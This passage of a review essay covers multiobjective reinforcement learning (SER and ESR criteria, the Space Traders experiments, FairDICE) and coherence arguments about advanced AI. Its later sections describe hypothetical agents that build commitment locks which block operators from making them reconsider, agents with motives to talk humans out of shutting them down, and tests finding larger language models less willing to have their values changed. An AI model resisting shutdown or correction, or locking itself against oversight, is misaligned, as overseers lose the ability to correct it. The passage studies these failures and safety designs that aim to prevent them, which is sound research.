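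An owner who loses such a bet may want to withdraw from the arrangement. In the run without slips, the second owner's expected reward, calculated from that owner's own beliefs, stayed high until the agent turned and then fell sharply. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement works only if the owners still honour it after the agent has settled their bets, so it isn't enough for the agent to keep to its plan.

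### Imposing one discount rate and one set of beliefs

A defender of fixed weights can reply that the agent should use one discount rate and one set of probabilities, whatever the people it serves think. Pitis observes that this choice by the designer would remove either kind of disagreement, but leaves open whether any discount rate is objectively correct.

The reply is stronger for probabilities. If red and green are in fact equally likely, the cake bet gives each owner 15 on average, while splitting gives each of them 20. The bet appealed to both owners only because both were badly wrong about the colour. Pitis similarly argues that the agent Desai and colleagues built, which serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs, gives poor results if it is better informed than the owners. A robot that uses its own probabilities can keep fixed weights and will split the cake every time. But it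 is difficult to persuade the owners to accept such a robot, because each expects 27 from the bet and only 20 from the split. Their acceptance matters because Critch's aim was to make shared control of powerful AI attractive enough that rivals would choose it over building competing systems.

A common discount rate is harder to justify, since evidence can correct a belief about the colour of a cake but may not show how much someone should care about next year. In a 2012 talk on the same work, Jackson and Yariv showed that even a reasonable compromise can override a unanimous preference. One person cares only about the first of three days, and another cares about all three equally. Both prefer the stream (1.1, 0.4, 1.6) to (1, 1, 1), since the first person gets 1.1 instead of 1 and the second gets 3.1 instead of 3. A planner who uses the average of their discount factors, 0.5, scores the first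 stream at 1.70 and the second at 1.75, and so chooses the second even though both people prefer the first.

When a designer chooses all of an agent's objectives, it is natural to use one discount rate and one set of beliefs for all of them, and the case for fixed weights is as strong as before. The case is weaker for an agent that serves several people or adopts objectives with different time scales. Such an agent can keep its starting weights, but to stay consistent it must apply them to each objective's value as judged from the start. If it later reapplies them to only the value still to come, it may abandon its plans.

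These failures don't favour non-linear rules, because they come from disagreement about time or probability rather than the shape of the rule. An agent that multiplies its objectives faces the same disagreements. But the failures do remove one advantage of fixed weights, that the agent needs no memory. It now needs a clock, or a running record of how well each party predicted what it saw. A resolute SER agent still needs more, because a fixed-weight robot that has seen red doesn't have to know what it would have done after green.

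## What multiobjective learning agents do in experiments

Agents that learn by trial and error face an extra difficulty with non-linear rules, because many learning algorithms improve one choice at a time, comparing the actions in each state by what can still follow. That comparison makes an SER agent abandon its plan after a coin toss. Researchers have measured the consequences in a small problem about an interplanetary delivery, where they can list every plan and see exactly what an agent loses.

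### Space Traders

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) introduced a problem called Space Traders. A ship leaves its home planet, delivers a shipment to a second planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take one of three routes. The direct route is fairly short but exposes the ship to pirates. The indirect route is slow and always safe. Teleporting takes no time but fails more often than the direct route. A failure on either leg ends the mission.

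| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect | 100% | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 90% | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleport | 85% | 0 |
| Back | Indirect | 100% | 10 |
| Back | Direct | 90% | 7.9 |
| Back | Teleport | 85% | 0 |

The first objective pays 1 if the ship gets home and 0 otherwise, so its average is the chance of success. The second is time, which counts as a negative number. The agent wants the shortest average time that is compatible with at least an 88 per cent chance of success, which is a threshold rule under SER. Without randomisation there are nine plans, with these average returns:

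| Route out | Back indirect | Back direct | Back by teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | (1, −22) | (0.9, −19.9) | (0.85, −12) |
| Direct | (0.9, −14.5) | (0.81, −12.61) | (0.765, −5.5) |
| Teleport | (0.85, −8.5) | (0.765, −6.715) | (0.7225, 0) |

The time for the second leg counts only if the ship completes the first. Flying out by the direct route and back by the indirect one, for example, takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 on average. This is the fastest of the three plans that reach 88 per cent.

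Suppose the ship has flown out direct and arrived safely. From here, the indirect route offers (1, −10), the direct route (0.9, −7.9) and teleporting (0.85, 0). Teleporting falls below the floor. The direct route is above it and faster than the indirect one. The agent therefore prefers to fly back direct, although it had planned not to, because it no longer counts the 10 per cent risk it ran on the way out.

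| Chooser | Route | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Direct out, then direct back instead of indirect | (0.81, −12.61), below the floor |
| Sophisticated | Indirect out, direct back | (0.9, −19.9), a dominated plan |
| Resolute | Direct out, indirect back | (0.9, −14.5) |

The behaviour fits these three labels, though Vamplew and colleagues do not use them. The sophisticated agent predicts that it will fly back direct, so it compares only the three plans that end that way. Only one of those reaches an 88 per cent chance of success, and it takes 5.4 units longer than the resolute plan, which has the same chance.

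Any agent that values success and speed would prefer the resolute plan, whether it judges plans by their averages or scores each mission separately. Both plans fail in 10 per cent of missions, and the resolute plan takes less time whether the mission succeeds (16 units against 20) or fails (1 unit against 19).

### What a record of past rewards leaves out

Adding accrued reward to the state works for an ESR agent but does not help here. The agent needs to know how likely it was to fail before it reached the second planet, and its accrued reward does not contain that information. Whichever route the ship took, it has received no reward for success by that point. The accrued reward does show how much time has passed, but the floor applies only to success.

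An agent keeps to its plan if it follows Machina's proposal and counts closed branches, the outcomes that were possible earlier but did not happen. If it flew out directly, it had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the second planet. Flying back directly therefore gives an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the floor, while the indirect route gives 0.9.

In 2007, Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati described the same difficulty in planning research, and Vamplew and colleagues reproduce their example. An agent takes a first action, which has a cost of 1 and leads to one of two branches, and then picks a sub-plan. Its goal is the lowest average cost with at least a 60 per cent chance of success.

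| Branch | Sub-plan | Further cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (probability 0.2) | Expensive | 50 | 100% |
| First (probability 0.2) | Cheap | 10 | 50% |
| Second (probability 0.8) | Expensive | 30 | 75% |
| Second (probability 0.8) | Free | 0 | 0% |

An agent that applies the floor to each branch rejects the cheap sub-plan on the first branch and takes the expensive one on both, for an average cost of 35 and an 80 per cent chance of success. Because the first branch is rare, the agent could take the cheap sub-plan there and still succeed 70 per cent of the time overall, at an average cost of 27. To see this from the first branch, it must know how likely that branch was and what it would have done on the other. Its mistake is milder than in Space Traders, because its plan succeeds more often than the best plan and so is not dominated.

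Switching to ESR removes the inconsistency but changes the goal. A single mission either succeeds or fails, so an ESR agent cannot aim for an 88 per cent success rate. It can only attach a penalty to failure, which makes its score a weighted sum of success and time. With a large penalty, it takes the indirect route both ways and spends 22 units of time, which Vamplew and colleagues consider far worse for the user than the 14.5 units of the best plan. No penalty makes the agent choose that plan, which is to fly out direct and back indirect, because it lies in a concave part of the set of available returns, where no weighted sum has its maximum.

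### Why a random mixture does better

An agent can do better on both objectives by randomising between plans. Vamplew and colleagues consider a ship that always returns by the indirect route but goes out by teleport with probability 0.65 and by the indirect route with probability 0.35. Its average return for success and time is (0.9025, −13.225), which is better on both than the best plan without randomisation. The gain is possible because taking the indirect route both ways always succeeds, while the agent needs only an 88% success rate, so it can save time by sometimes using a faster, riskier plan.

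The agent can save still more time by teleporting out with probability 0.8. It then averages (0.88, −11.2), which just meets the floor.

Randomising does not stop the agent from changing its plan. At the second planet, an agent that applies the 88 per cent floor afresh would again choose to teleport with probability 0.8 and take the indirect route otherwise. Its chance of success is then 88 per cent on each leg, so it completes only about 77 per cent of missions. Vamplew and colleagues point out that, for many problems, users may prefer a policy whose results vary less from one episode to the next. They therefore still see a need for methods that find the best plan that does not involve randomising.

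### Twenty runs of each method

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning agents could find that plan. The agents used versions of Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates each action's return by assuming the agent will later choose whatever looks best at that point. Each version had 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes. A run succeeded if the agent's final policy was to fly out direct and back indirect.

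The baseline version succeeded in one run. It ended with the sophisticated plan in 13 runs, the indirect route both ways in four, and a plan with only an 85 per cent chance of success in two.

Noise in the estimates explains why the results varied. After each episode the algorithm moves its estimates a small, fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result, so a lucky or unlucky streak can push a plan's estimate across the 88 per cent threshold. In a problem with one objective, such errors do little harm, because an action that wrongly looks best is usually almost as good as the best. With a threshold, two plans can look equally acceptable while their true returns are far apart. In one run, the agent briefly favoured the direct route both ways after several unlikely successes in a row.

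The researchers then repeated the runs with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, which let the estimates settle. The baseline now ended with the sophisticated plan in all 20 runs. Since more accurate estimates made the agent reach this dominated result reliably, the runs show that the result comes from deciding one state at a time.

The researchers first tried redesigning the rewards. They changed the reward for a failed mission from 0 to −1 and moved the floor to 0.76, which corresponds to 88 per cent on the new scale. The algorithm records the rewards it expected from its past actions, not the ones it received. With the new rewards, this record stands at −0.1 after a direct flight out, even if no pirates came, because it still counts the risk that they would. Adding the direct route back brings the total to 0.7, below the floor, while the indirect route brings it to 0.9. The redesign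 raised the number of successes to 10, and to 20 with the falling learning rate.

Whether this remedy works depends on the layout of the problem. When the researchers added an intermediate stop to the direct route out, the penalty came later and the record was again zero when the ship reached the second planet. The agent then found the best plan in none of the 20 runs.

Another version gave the agent statistics about other episodes. It estimated the chance of reaching each state and the average return in episodes that missed it, then scored an action by applying the threshold rule to

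(chance of reaching this state) × (total return if the agent takes the action) + (chance of missing it) × (average return in other episodes)

This is Machina's method with estimates instead of known probabilities. The agent succeeded in 15 runs, and in all 20 runs with the falling learning rate.

But it failed completely when the researchers swapped the times of the two legs. The best plan was then to fly out indirect and back direct, for (0.9, −15.5). With the falling learning rate, the agent settled in all 20 runs on flying out direct and back indirect, a dominated plan that averages (0.9, −18.7). This happened because the agent explores while it learns. It tries risky routes that sometimes fail before the second planet, so it underestimates its chance of getting there by the safe route and rejects the direct route back as too risky. The baseline's forward-looking comparison would have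 led to the right plan here, because flying back direct was the right choice.

Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, also tested a version that gathered these statistics only while the agent followed the policy it currently rated best. This version found the right plan in 13 runs on the original problem and 6 on the altered one. Ding's explanation is that the statistics describe the agent's current policy, which may not be the one it should be looking for. A resolute agent needs to know what it would have done on other branches, which an agent that is still learning does not yet know.

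In the last method, the agent chose one of the nine plans at the start of each episode and followed it to the end. Reinforcement learning researchers call a ready-made course of actions like this an option. The agent succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, and in all 20 with the falling learning rate. Since it made no further choices after picking a plan, its six failures must have come from noise.

| Method | Successes, fixed learning rate | Successes, falling learning rate | Successes on an altered problem |
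|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | Not reported |
| Redesigned rewards | 10 | 20 | 0 (extra stop) |
| Statistics from all episodes | 15 | 20 | 0 (times swapped) |
| Statistics from the current best policy | 13 | 13 | 6 (times swapped) |
| Options | 14 | 20 | 13 (times swapped) |

Options are the closest analogue of resolute choice in these experiments, and the only method that was right in most runs on both problems. But the agent could not leave its plan once it had started, so the result shows that commitment helps, but not that an agent free to re-plan would stick to its original choice. Options also become impractical in larger problems, because there are far too many plans to list.

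The naive pattern hardly appears in the results. Only one final policy on the original problem was to fly direct both ways, and noise accounts for it. Q-learning tends to turn a naive agent into a sophisticated one, because the estimates for the first leg come to reflect what the agent does on the second. To see an agent set out on the best plan and then abandon it, researchers would have to give it correct estimates for whole plans and let it re-plan at the second planet.

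### Optimising the policy as a whole

Newer algorithms neither decide state by state nor list every plan. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents one that learns an SER policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It works out how often the agent should be in each state and take each action there. The average return on each objective is a sum over those frequencies, so the algorithm can choose them all together to maximise a rule that favours balanced returns.

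For example, suppose an agent with the product rule chooses once between (1, 4) and (3, 1), which have products of 4 and 3. Its best policy takes the first action with probability 7/12, which gives an average of about (1.83, 2.75) and a product of about 5.04. The algorithm finds both this policy and the weights it implies, about 0.55 and 0.36, under which the two actions tie.

The researchers also tested FairDICE in a grid of four rooms with three goals, each of which counts as a separate objective. The recorded episodes came from an agent that moved at random. They measured balance with an index that equals 1 when all the returns are equal:

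| Policy | Sum of returns | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Maximise the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Maximise the product | 0.082 | 0.996 |

The product rule achieved almost perfect balance while giving up about 5 per cent of the total.

In *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), Adema, Galliamov and colleagues reproduced the four-room results once they had the original code. But they also found a programming error in the experiments with simulated robots, which the original researchers confirmed. The error made the algorithm ignore its own calculations and imitate the recorded behaviour. Once corrected, the algorithm clearly beat plain imitation on one set of robot data, but it did worse than imitation at most settings of a key parameter. The method's good results in small problems are therefore sound, but its performance in complex ones depends heavily on tuning. It also requires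 a strictly concave rule, which excludes a hard threshold like the one in Space Traders.

AETDICE, the 2026 algorithm from the same research group, handles both SER and ESR. Kim and colleagues tested it on a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The ESR policy served both groups in every episode, while the SER policy served only one group, picked at random. In one situation where the taxi had already served the first group three times, the ESR policy switched to the second group. The SER policy continued serving the first because its choices do not depend on accrued reward.

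The same algorithm trained both policies, so this is good evidence that the two criteria lead to different behaviour and that only the ESR agent uses its memory. Kim and colleagues also tried scoring rules that are non-linear both within episodes and across them. A policy with such a rule sometimes turned to the second group and sometimes stayed with the first. This kind of agent needs both a record of past rewards and a plan that takes other episodes into account.

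Neither algorithm removes the conflict between an SER agent's plan and its later preferences. Both compute a policy before the agent acts, and the agent then follows it. Once a taxi has picked the first group at random, it would score higher under the product rule for that episode alone by serving both groups from then on. It still serves only one group because it follows the policy without reconsidering.

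### Memory without a use for it

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested memory in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and look for food. In one task, killing a harmless animal counts as a violation. The animals are easy food, and an unrestricted agent kills at least one animal in 95 per cent of episodes.

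The researchers trained an ESR agent whose rule gave almost no credit for the game score in episodes with more than one violation. The agent could see its running totals. They compared it with an agent that used fixed weights and with one that had to keep its average number of violations below a limit.

| Agent | Average game score | Episodes with more than one violation |
|---|---|---|
| ESR with a limit per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% |
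| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% |
| Fixed weights | 35.3 | 13.8% |

To test whether the record alone explained the difference, they gave it to agents with fixed weights. In their worst episodes, these agents had about as many violations as other fixed-weight agents with similar scores. The comparison with the ESR agent is inexact because the fixed-weight agent they report had a lower game score, 32.5. But the result matches theory, since an agent maximizing a weighted sum has no reason to act differently after a violation than before one.

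The experiment does not show how much the ESR agent needs its record, because the researchers did not train an ESR agent without one. It also provides no evidence about non-linear SER, because the agents that Singh and colleagues call SER agents all use fixed weights.

### Three schedules for toxic work

Mertens and colleagues compared SER, ESR and per-step scoring on a work-scheduling problem. Three employees rotate among three tasks for 30 days, and each employee's exposure to a toxic substance is a separate objective. The daily dose depends on the task and is lower for more skilled employees, with some random variation. Each employee's score drops steeply around a dose of 25 a day in the per-step version, and around 400 a month in the other two.

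| Criterion | Schedule that the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Per-step scoring | Employees mostly stay on the tasks that match their skill |
| ESR | Employees switch tasks, and everyone's monthly dose stays near 400 |
| SER | The two most skilled rotate and mostly stay below 400, while the least skilled takes far more |

The first schedule gives the most skilled employee the most toxic task because the dose, about 17.5 a day, is safe by the daily standard. Over 30 days this adds up to about 525, well above the monthly level, but per-step scoring does not count the total. The ESR schedule has the opposite weakness, as it sometimes exceeds the daily level.

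The contrast between ESR and SER is less convincing. Each criterion was tested with a different learning algorithm, and each algorithm was run only three times. The stated doses also suggest that the ESR agent did not find its best schedule. If the least skilled employee did the most toxic task every day, the other two would be safe, and the schedule would score nearly 2 out of a possible 3 under either criterion. Monthly doses near 400 for everyone score only about 1.5. The fairer schedule may therefore be due more to the algorithm than to ESR. The taxi experiment used one algorithm for both criteria, so it is better evidence of how they differ.

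The example also shows that a non-linear rule does not always favour balance. Once an employee's dose is far above 400, more exposure barely lowers the score, so concentrating the harm on one person can score higher than spreading it. When Mertens and colleagues trained an agent on all three criteria at once, it put the least skilled employee on the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent did.

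### An untested prediction

The losses in these experiments come from the agents' own planning or from errors in learning. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an adversary could get a multiobjective learning agent to give something up to keep what it could have kept anyway.

Space Traders would be a convenient environment for testing whether these agents can be exploited. The sophisticated agent spends 19.9 units of time on average, but would spend 14.5 if it could not fly directly back. A trader could therefore charge the agent up to 5.4 units of time for a navigation lock that blocks the direct route, although the agent could fly the same route without the lock. An agent that commits to a whole plan would not need the lock. If Q-learning agents bought it and agents with options did not, the experiment would connect the dominated plans already observed in experiments to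 the exploitation that philosophers and economists predict.

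## What follows for coherence arguments about advanced AI

Some researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, has four steps:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to follow a dominated plan.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated plans.
3. They will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.
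4. Such agents tend to gather power and resources, and to resist anyone who tries to shut them down or change their goals.

Writers on AI safety often credit the first step to "coherence theorems", but Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but their theorem is not about dominated plans. Savage's theorem is similar, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with undominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

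That leaves money pumps, which rest on assumptions that an agent's designer can reject. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, and an agent with incomplete preferences can escape the pump for completeness by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson also asks what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument depends on a prediction of what AI agents will do. If an agent can violate a requirement of rationality without losing anything, the violation gives it no reason to change.

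### What non-linear agents add

Thornley's counterexample depends on an agent with incomplete preferences, but the resolute SER agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The agent violates independence, yet if it picks a Pareto-optimal plan and keeps to it, no other plan dominates what it does. The first step would therefore fail even if every advanced agent had complete preferences.

Within any one problem, the resolute agent's plan also maximises some weighted sum of its objectives, so a defender can still make the weaker claim that an observer can describe the agent as an expected utility maximiser. But if the agent plans one task at a time, its implied weights will differ between tasks, so the observer can't use them to predict what it will do next.

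The ESR agent maximises expected utility over complete histories, but we can predict very little about its behaviour from that alone. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses the AI researcher Rohin Shah's point that even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises some utility function.

| Agent | What an observer would see | Does it lose anything? |
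|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The same rate of exchange between objectives in every problem | No, given one discount rate and one set of beliefs |
| ESR with memory | Different choices from the same state, depending on what the agent has already received | No |
| Resolute SER | Choices that depend on options no longer available | No |
| Sophisticated SER | Payments to remove its own options or to avoid news | Yes, if someone sells it protection |
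| Naive SER | Plans begun and then dropped, and repeated payments for changes | Yes |

None of these patterns shows whether the agent would seek power. Suppose an agent turns resources into two goods and uses the minimum rule. With r units it makes r/2 of each good and scores r/2, so it always wants more resources, just as an agent with equal weights would. An agent that only needs 50 units of each good gains nothing from a 51st unit of either, but it may still want a reserve if that would raise its chance of reaching the target from 99 to 99.9 per cent. The incentive to seek power depends mostly on how much extra units raise the agent's score once the totals are high, and this can vary among both linear and non-linear agents.

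Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many arguments in this area assume agents that do something like maximise expected utility. The sophisticated SER agent will pay to have fewer options, which makes it an awkward case for any account that equates power with having more of them.

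### The pressure to stop losing

An agent that can be exploited today may not remain exploitable. Grace describes three ways incoherence creates pressure for change. The agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or more coherent agents may outcompete it.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the program simply values better memberships and money but weighs them differently at each step, it is wasting money by its own standards, though it might instead have wanted exactly that sequence. Grace expects an agent that reforms its preferences to stay much as it was, but with less internal conflict.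 For example, one that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball will probably settle on about twelve. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively, which Grace sees as at least a weak push towards dangerous behaviour. The strength of this push is unclear, since people still show Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

Grace describes a pressure against waste, and an SER agent that re-plans can stop wasting things without adopting fixed weights, either by keeping its plans or by switching to ESR. If reform changes the agent only a little, it will most likely keep its plans, because that preserves its aim of a good balance on average.

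The agent's makers may prefer something simpler. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers used 20 datasets to train models to stick to the probabilities they had stated and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The utilities came with each problem, so this training teaches a model to serve a given objective but does not determine its own objectives. Training also does not always remove losses. In Space Traders, the baseline learners settled on a dominated plan more reliably when their estimates improved. Competition penalises only actual losses, so a money pump that nobody runs has no effect.

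Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences are also under pressure, because they would gain by committing in advance. In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

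John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If both give up their vetoes beforehand, John's rises to 2 and David's to 2.5, because the chance of anchovy is still one half but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. If the two situations are not equally likely, they can randomise whether to give up each veto so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these will tend to fill them and become a utility maximiser.

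Thornley replies that the vetoes cause the loss, because they make the pair judge one trade at a time. The pair could instead rule out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for both and better for one, and choose freely among the rest. This rule avoids the loss without filling the gaps in the pair's preferences. It requires the pair to know which trades it will be offered, or at least how likely each one is. But Thornley argues that an agent without that foresight will not notice what it is missing, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

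Thornley accepts that a designer with more foresight than the agent might fill the gaps on its behalf. This concession matters because training can penalise losses that the agent never notices.

Neither side's case requires linear aggregation. If John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John will want to take back the veto he gave up, so the improvement lasts only if he keeps the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell treat the choice among undominated agreements as a bargaining problem, which John and David could solve by maximising the product of their gains. On their argument, a non-linear agent has a reason to commit itself but no reason to give up its non-linear rule.

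Salamon, in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, asks whether capable minds must converge on expected utility. There may be several simple patterns for a mind, each of which reinforces itself once a mind starts to follow it. One possible example, which Salamon credits to Garrabrant, is an economy, which becomes more capable over time but violates independence. Suppose two firms have 100 units of money each, and the first spends 40 preparing for a drought. If no drought comes, it controls 60 of the remaining 160 units, whereas it would have controlled half if drought had been impossible. The possibility of a drought has therefore changed what the economy will produce without one, which violates independence.

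Salamon calls this only a possible example, because there is no known mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders. Salamon also knows of no such account of how an expected utility maximiser stops parts of itself from acquiring new goals. Other stable kinds of mind might also be deadly. A commenter on the post argues that the danger comes from caring about the future state of the world, which doesn't require exact expected utility maximisation.

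### Agents that bind their later selves

A sophisticated SER agent will pay for a commitment device that holds it to a plan it would otherwise abandon. An AI agent might be able to build such a device itself by rewriting its code, deleting the information that would lead it to deviate, or handing the later choice to a program it cannot interrupt.

Any of these would make the agent harder to oversee, even if its goals were harmless. A lock that stops the agent from reconsidering its plan may also stop an operator from making it reconsider. Agents with fixed weights or ESR have no such conflict with their later selves, although they may still resist people's attempts to change their goals. A naive agent has no reason to build a lock, because it doesn't expect to change its mind.

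An agent doesn't need a lock if its designer makes it resolute from the start, for instance by having its scoring rule count closed branches, as Machina proposed. The plan must then include what to do if an operator intervenes. Otherwise the agent may resist an instruction to stop as it would a temptation to abandon the plan. Overseers also need access to the agent's record of closed branches, or they may mistake a choice that serves overall balance for favouritism.

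### Safety designs with non-linear rules

Despite these complications, some safety researchers want agents to use non-linear rules. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, want to stop any one objective from dominating the rest. They hope this will also limit the damage when an objective is a poor measure of what people care about. A strict minimum rule would go too far, because with dozens of objectives almost every action makes something worse, and the agent would do nothing. They propose transforming the value x of each objective and adding the results:

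f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 3 counts as 1.39 and a loss of 2 counts as −6.39. The agent therefore refuses an action worth (3, −2), which an agent with equal weights would accept.

They tested the rule in four small grid worlds, with one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects such as broken bottles. All the rules they compared performed about equally well after 5,000 training episodes, but some made fewer mistakes while learning. In the world with breakable bottles, the new rule averaged 5.57 during training and a threshold rule averaged 2.55. But when the researchers multiplied the side-effect reward by 100, the new rule fell to −4.33 and the threshold rule only to −0.21. The new rule's performance therefore depends on the units designers use for each objective.

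The agent applies f to its estimates of the average return from each action, as a re-planning SER agent would, and this leaves it open to exploitation. Suppose it can do nothing, for (0, 0), or toss a coin that yields either (3, −1) or (−1, 3). The toss averages (1, 1), which scores 1.39, so the agent tosses. Either result scores −0.33, so the agent will swap it for a guaranteed (−0.1, −0.1), which scores −0.21. Unless it has learned to expect that offer, it ends up with less of both objectives than if it had done nothing. If it applied f to the totals of each completed episode, it would be an ESR agent and would refuse the toss.

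Smith and colleagues also consider homeostatic objectives, which have an ideal level, such as a comfortable temperature. One of their rules subtracts the square of the deviation from that level. This removes one motive for unlimited accumulation, since too much is as bad as too little. But the order of calculation again matters. If half the days are 5 degrees too hot and half are 5 degrees too cold, an agent that averages the temperatures first will calculate no deviation. The researchers avoid this by measuring the size of each deviation, regardless of direction. They also suggest that the agent ask a human for help when its rule vetoes an action that a weighted sum would have chosen and the agent has no other workable plan.

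Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a lexicographic order to make an agent obey instructions about shutting down. They rank obedience first and task value second, so an obedient act worth (1, 0) beats a disobedient one worth (0, 30), and among obedient acts the agent chooses the most useful. They prefer this to giving the agent a bonus for obedience, because a finite bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. A bonus of 11 is enough for one task worth at most 10, but an agent with three such tasks could gain 30 by ignoring the instruction. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because it could no longer tell a good result from a bad one.

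The coin pump doesn't work on this agent, because a lexicographic order satisfies independence. Small risks are a bigger problem. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive, since every trip carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear. But the agent may still be unsure whether it will receive the instruction. If checking its receiver again would reduce the chance of missing a shutdown signal by one in a billion, the agent must check, however much this interferes with its task. A designer could tell it to ignore such small differences, but its preferences might then become circular, and it could be exploited by pumps that need no chance events.

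Their model also takes the human's instruction as given. Suppose the agent can influence the instruction, and would get (1, 30) if the human let it finish and (1, 10) if the human told it to stop early. It obeys in both cases, so the agent prefers the outcome with the higher task value and has a reason to talk the human out of stopping it.

To remove that motive, Thornley (2025) proposes, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent picks at random between a shorter and a longer run, and it will not give up anything to change when shutdown happens. These gaps in its preferences expose it to money pumps, which it avoids by making a plan and keeping to it. Thornley acknowledges that some philosophers consider this irrational, but replies that a designer needs to know only whether an agent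 can do it.

That is a good answer to Gustafsson, but it requires the designer to instil both gaps in the agent's preferences and a habit of keeping to plans. Thornley has also conceded elsewhere that such an agent might not mind having its gaps filled in, and it might then lose the property that keeps it safe.

### What tests of language models show

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how closely current AI resembles an expected utility maximiser. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random variation. Larger models were more consistent in several ways:

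- In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples.
- The utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes.
- When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Other results in the paper fit the coherence argument less well. GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, meaning that its discount rate fell as the delay grew, and this pattern fitted larger models better. Hyperbolic discounters tend to change their minds as a date approaches, so in this respect the larger models looked less consistent over time. But every question included an immediate payment as one option, so the experiment did not show any model reversing a plan. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that discount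 rates in small models varied greatly from trial to trial.

The results on power and control were also mixed. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, and attitudes to other kinds of power showed no trend with size. But larger models were less willing to have their values changed, as expected from the fourth step of the argument.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the models are as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues suggest. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and checked whether models chose the more attractive versions at least as often. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-point curves never dipped, and the figure for individual models ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. Yet when models compared two versions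 of the same outcome directly, they chose the more attractive one 97 per cent of the time. Reasoning helped more consistently than size did:

| Model | Curves without a dip, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is harsh because a single small dip counts as a failure. Even the lowest-scoring model's curves were close to a steady trend, so the percentages probably exaggerate the incoherence. But failures were more common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom than for those about life and species, and uniform random error would not explain that difference.

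Two other papers suggest that a model's utilities may be coherent in one setting but not govern its behaviour in others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to some of seven models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest, but the paper is mainly about a gap between such utilities and behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries shift with the deployment context. A resolute SER agent's implied weights also change from problem to problem, but for language models a simpler explanation is that the context changes the role the model plays.

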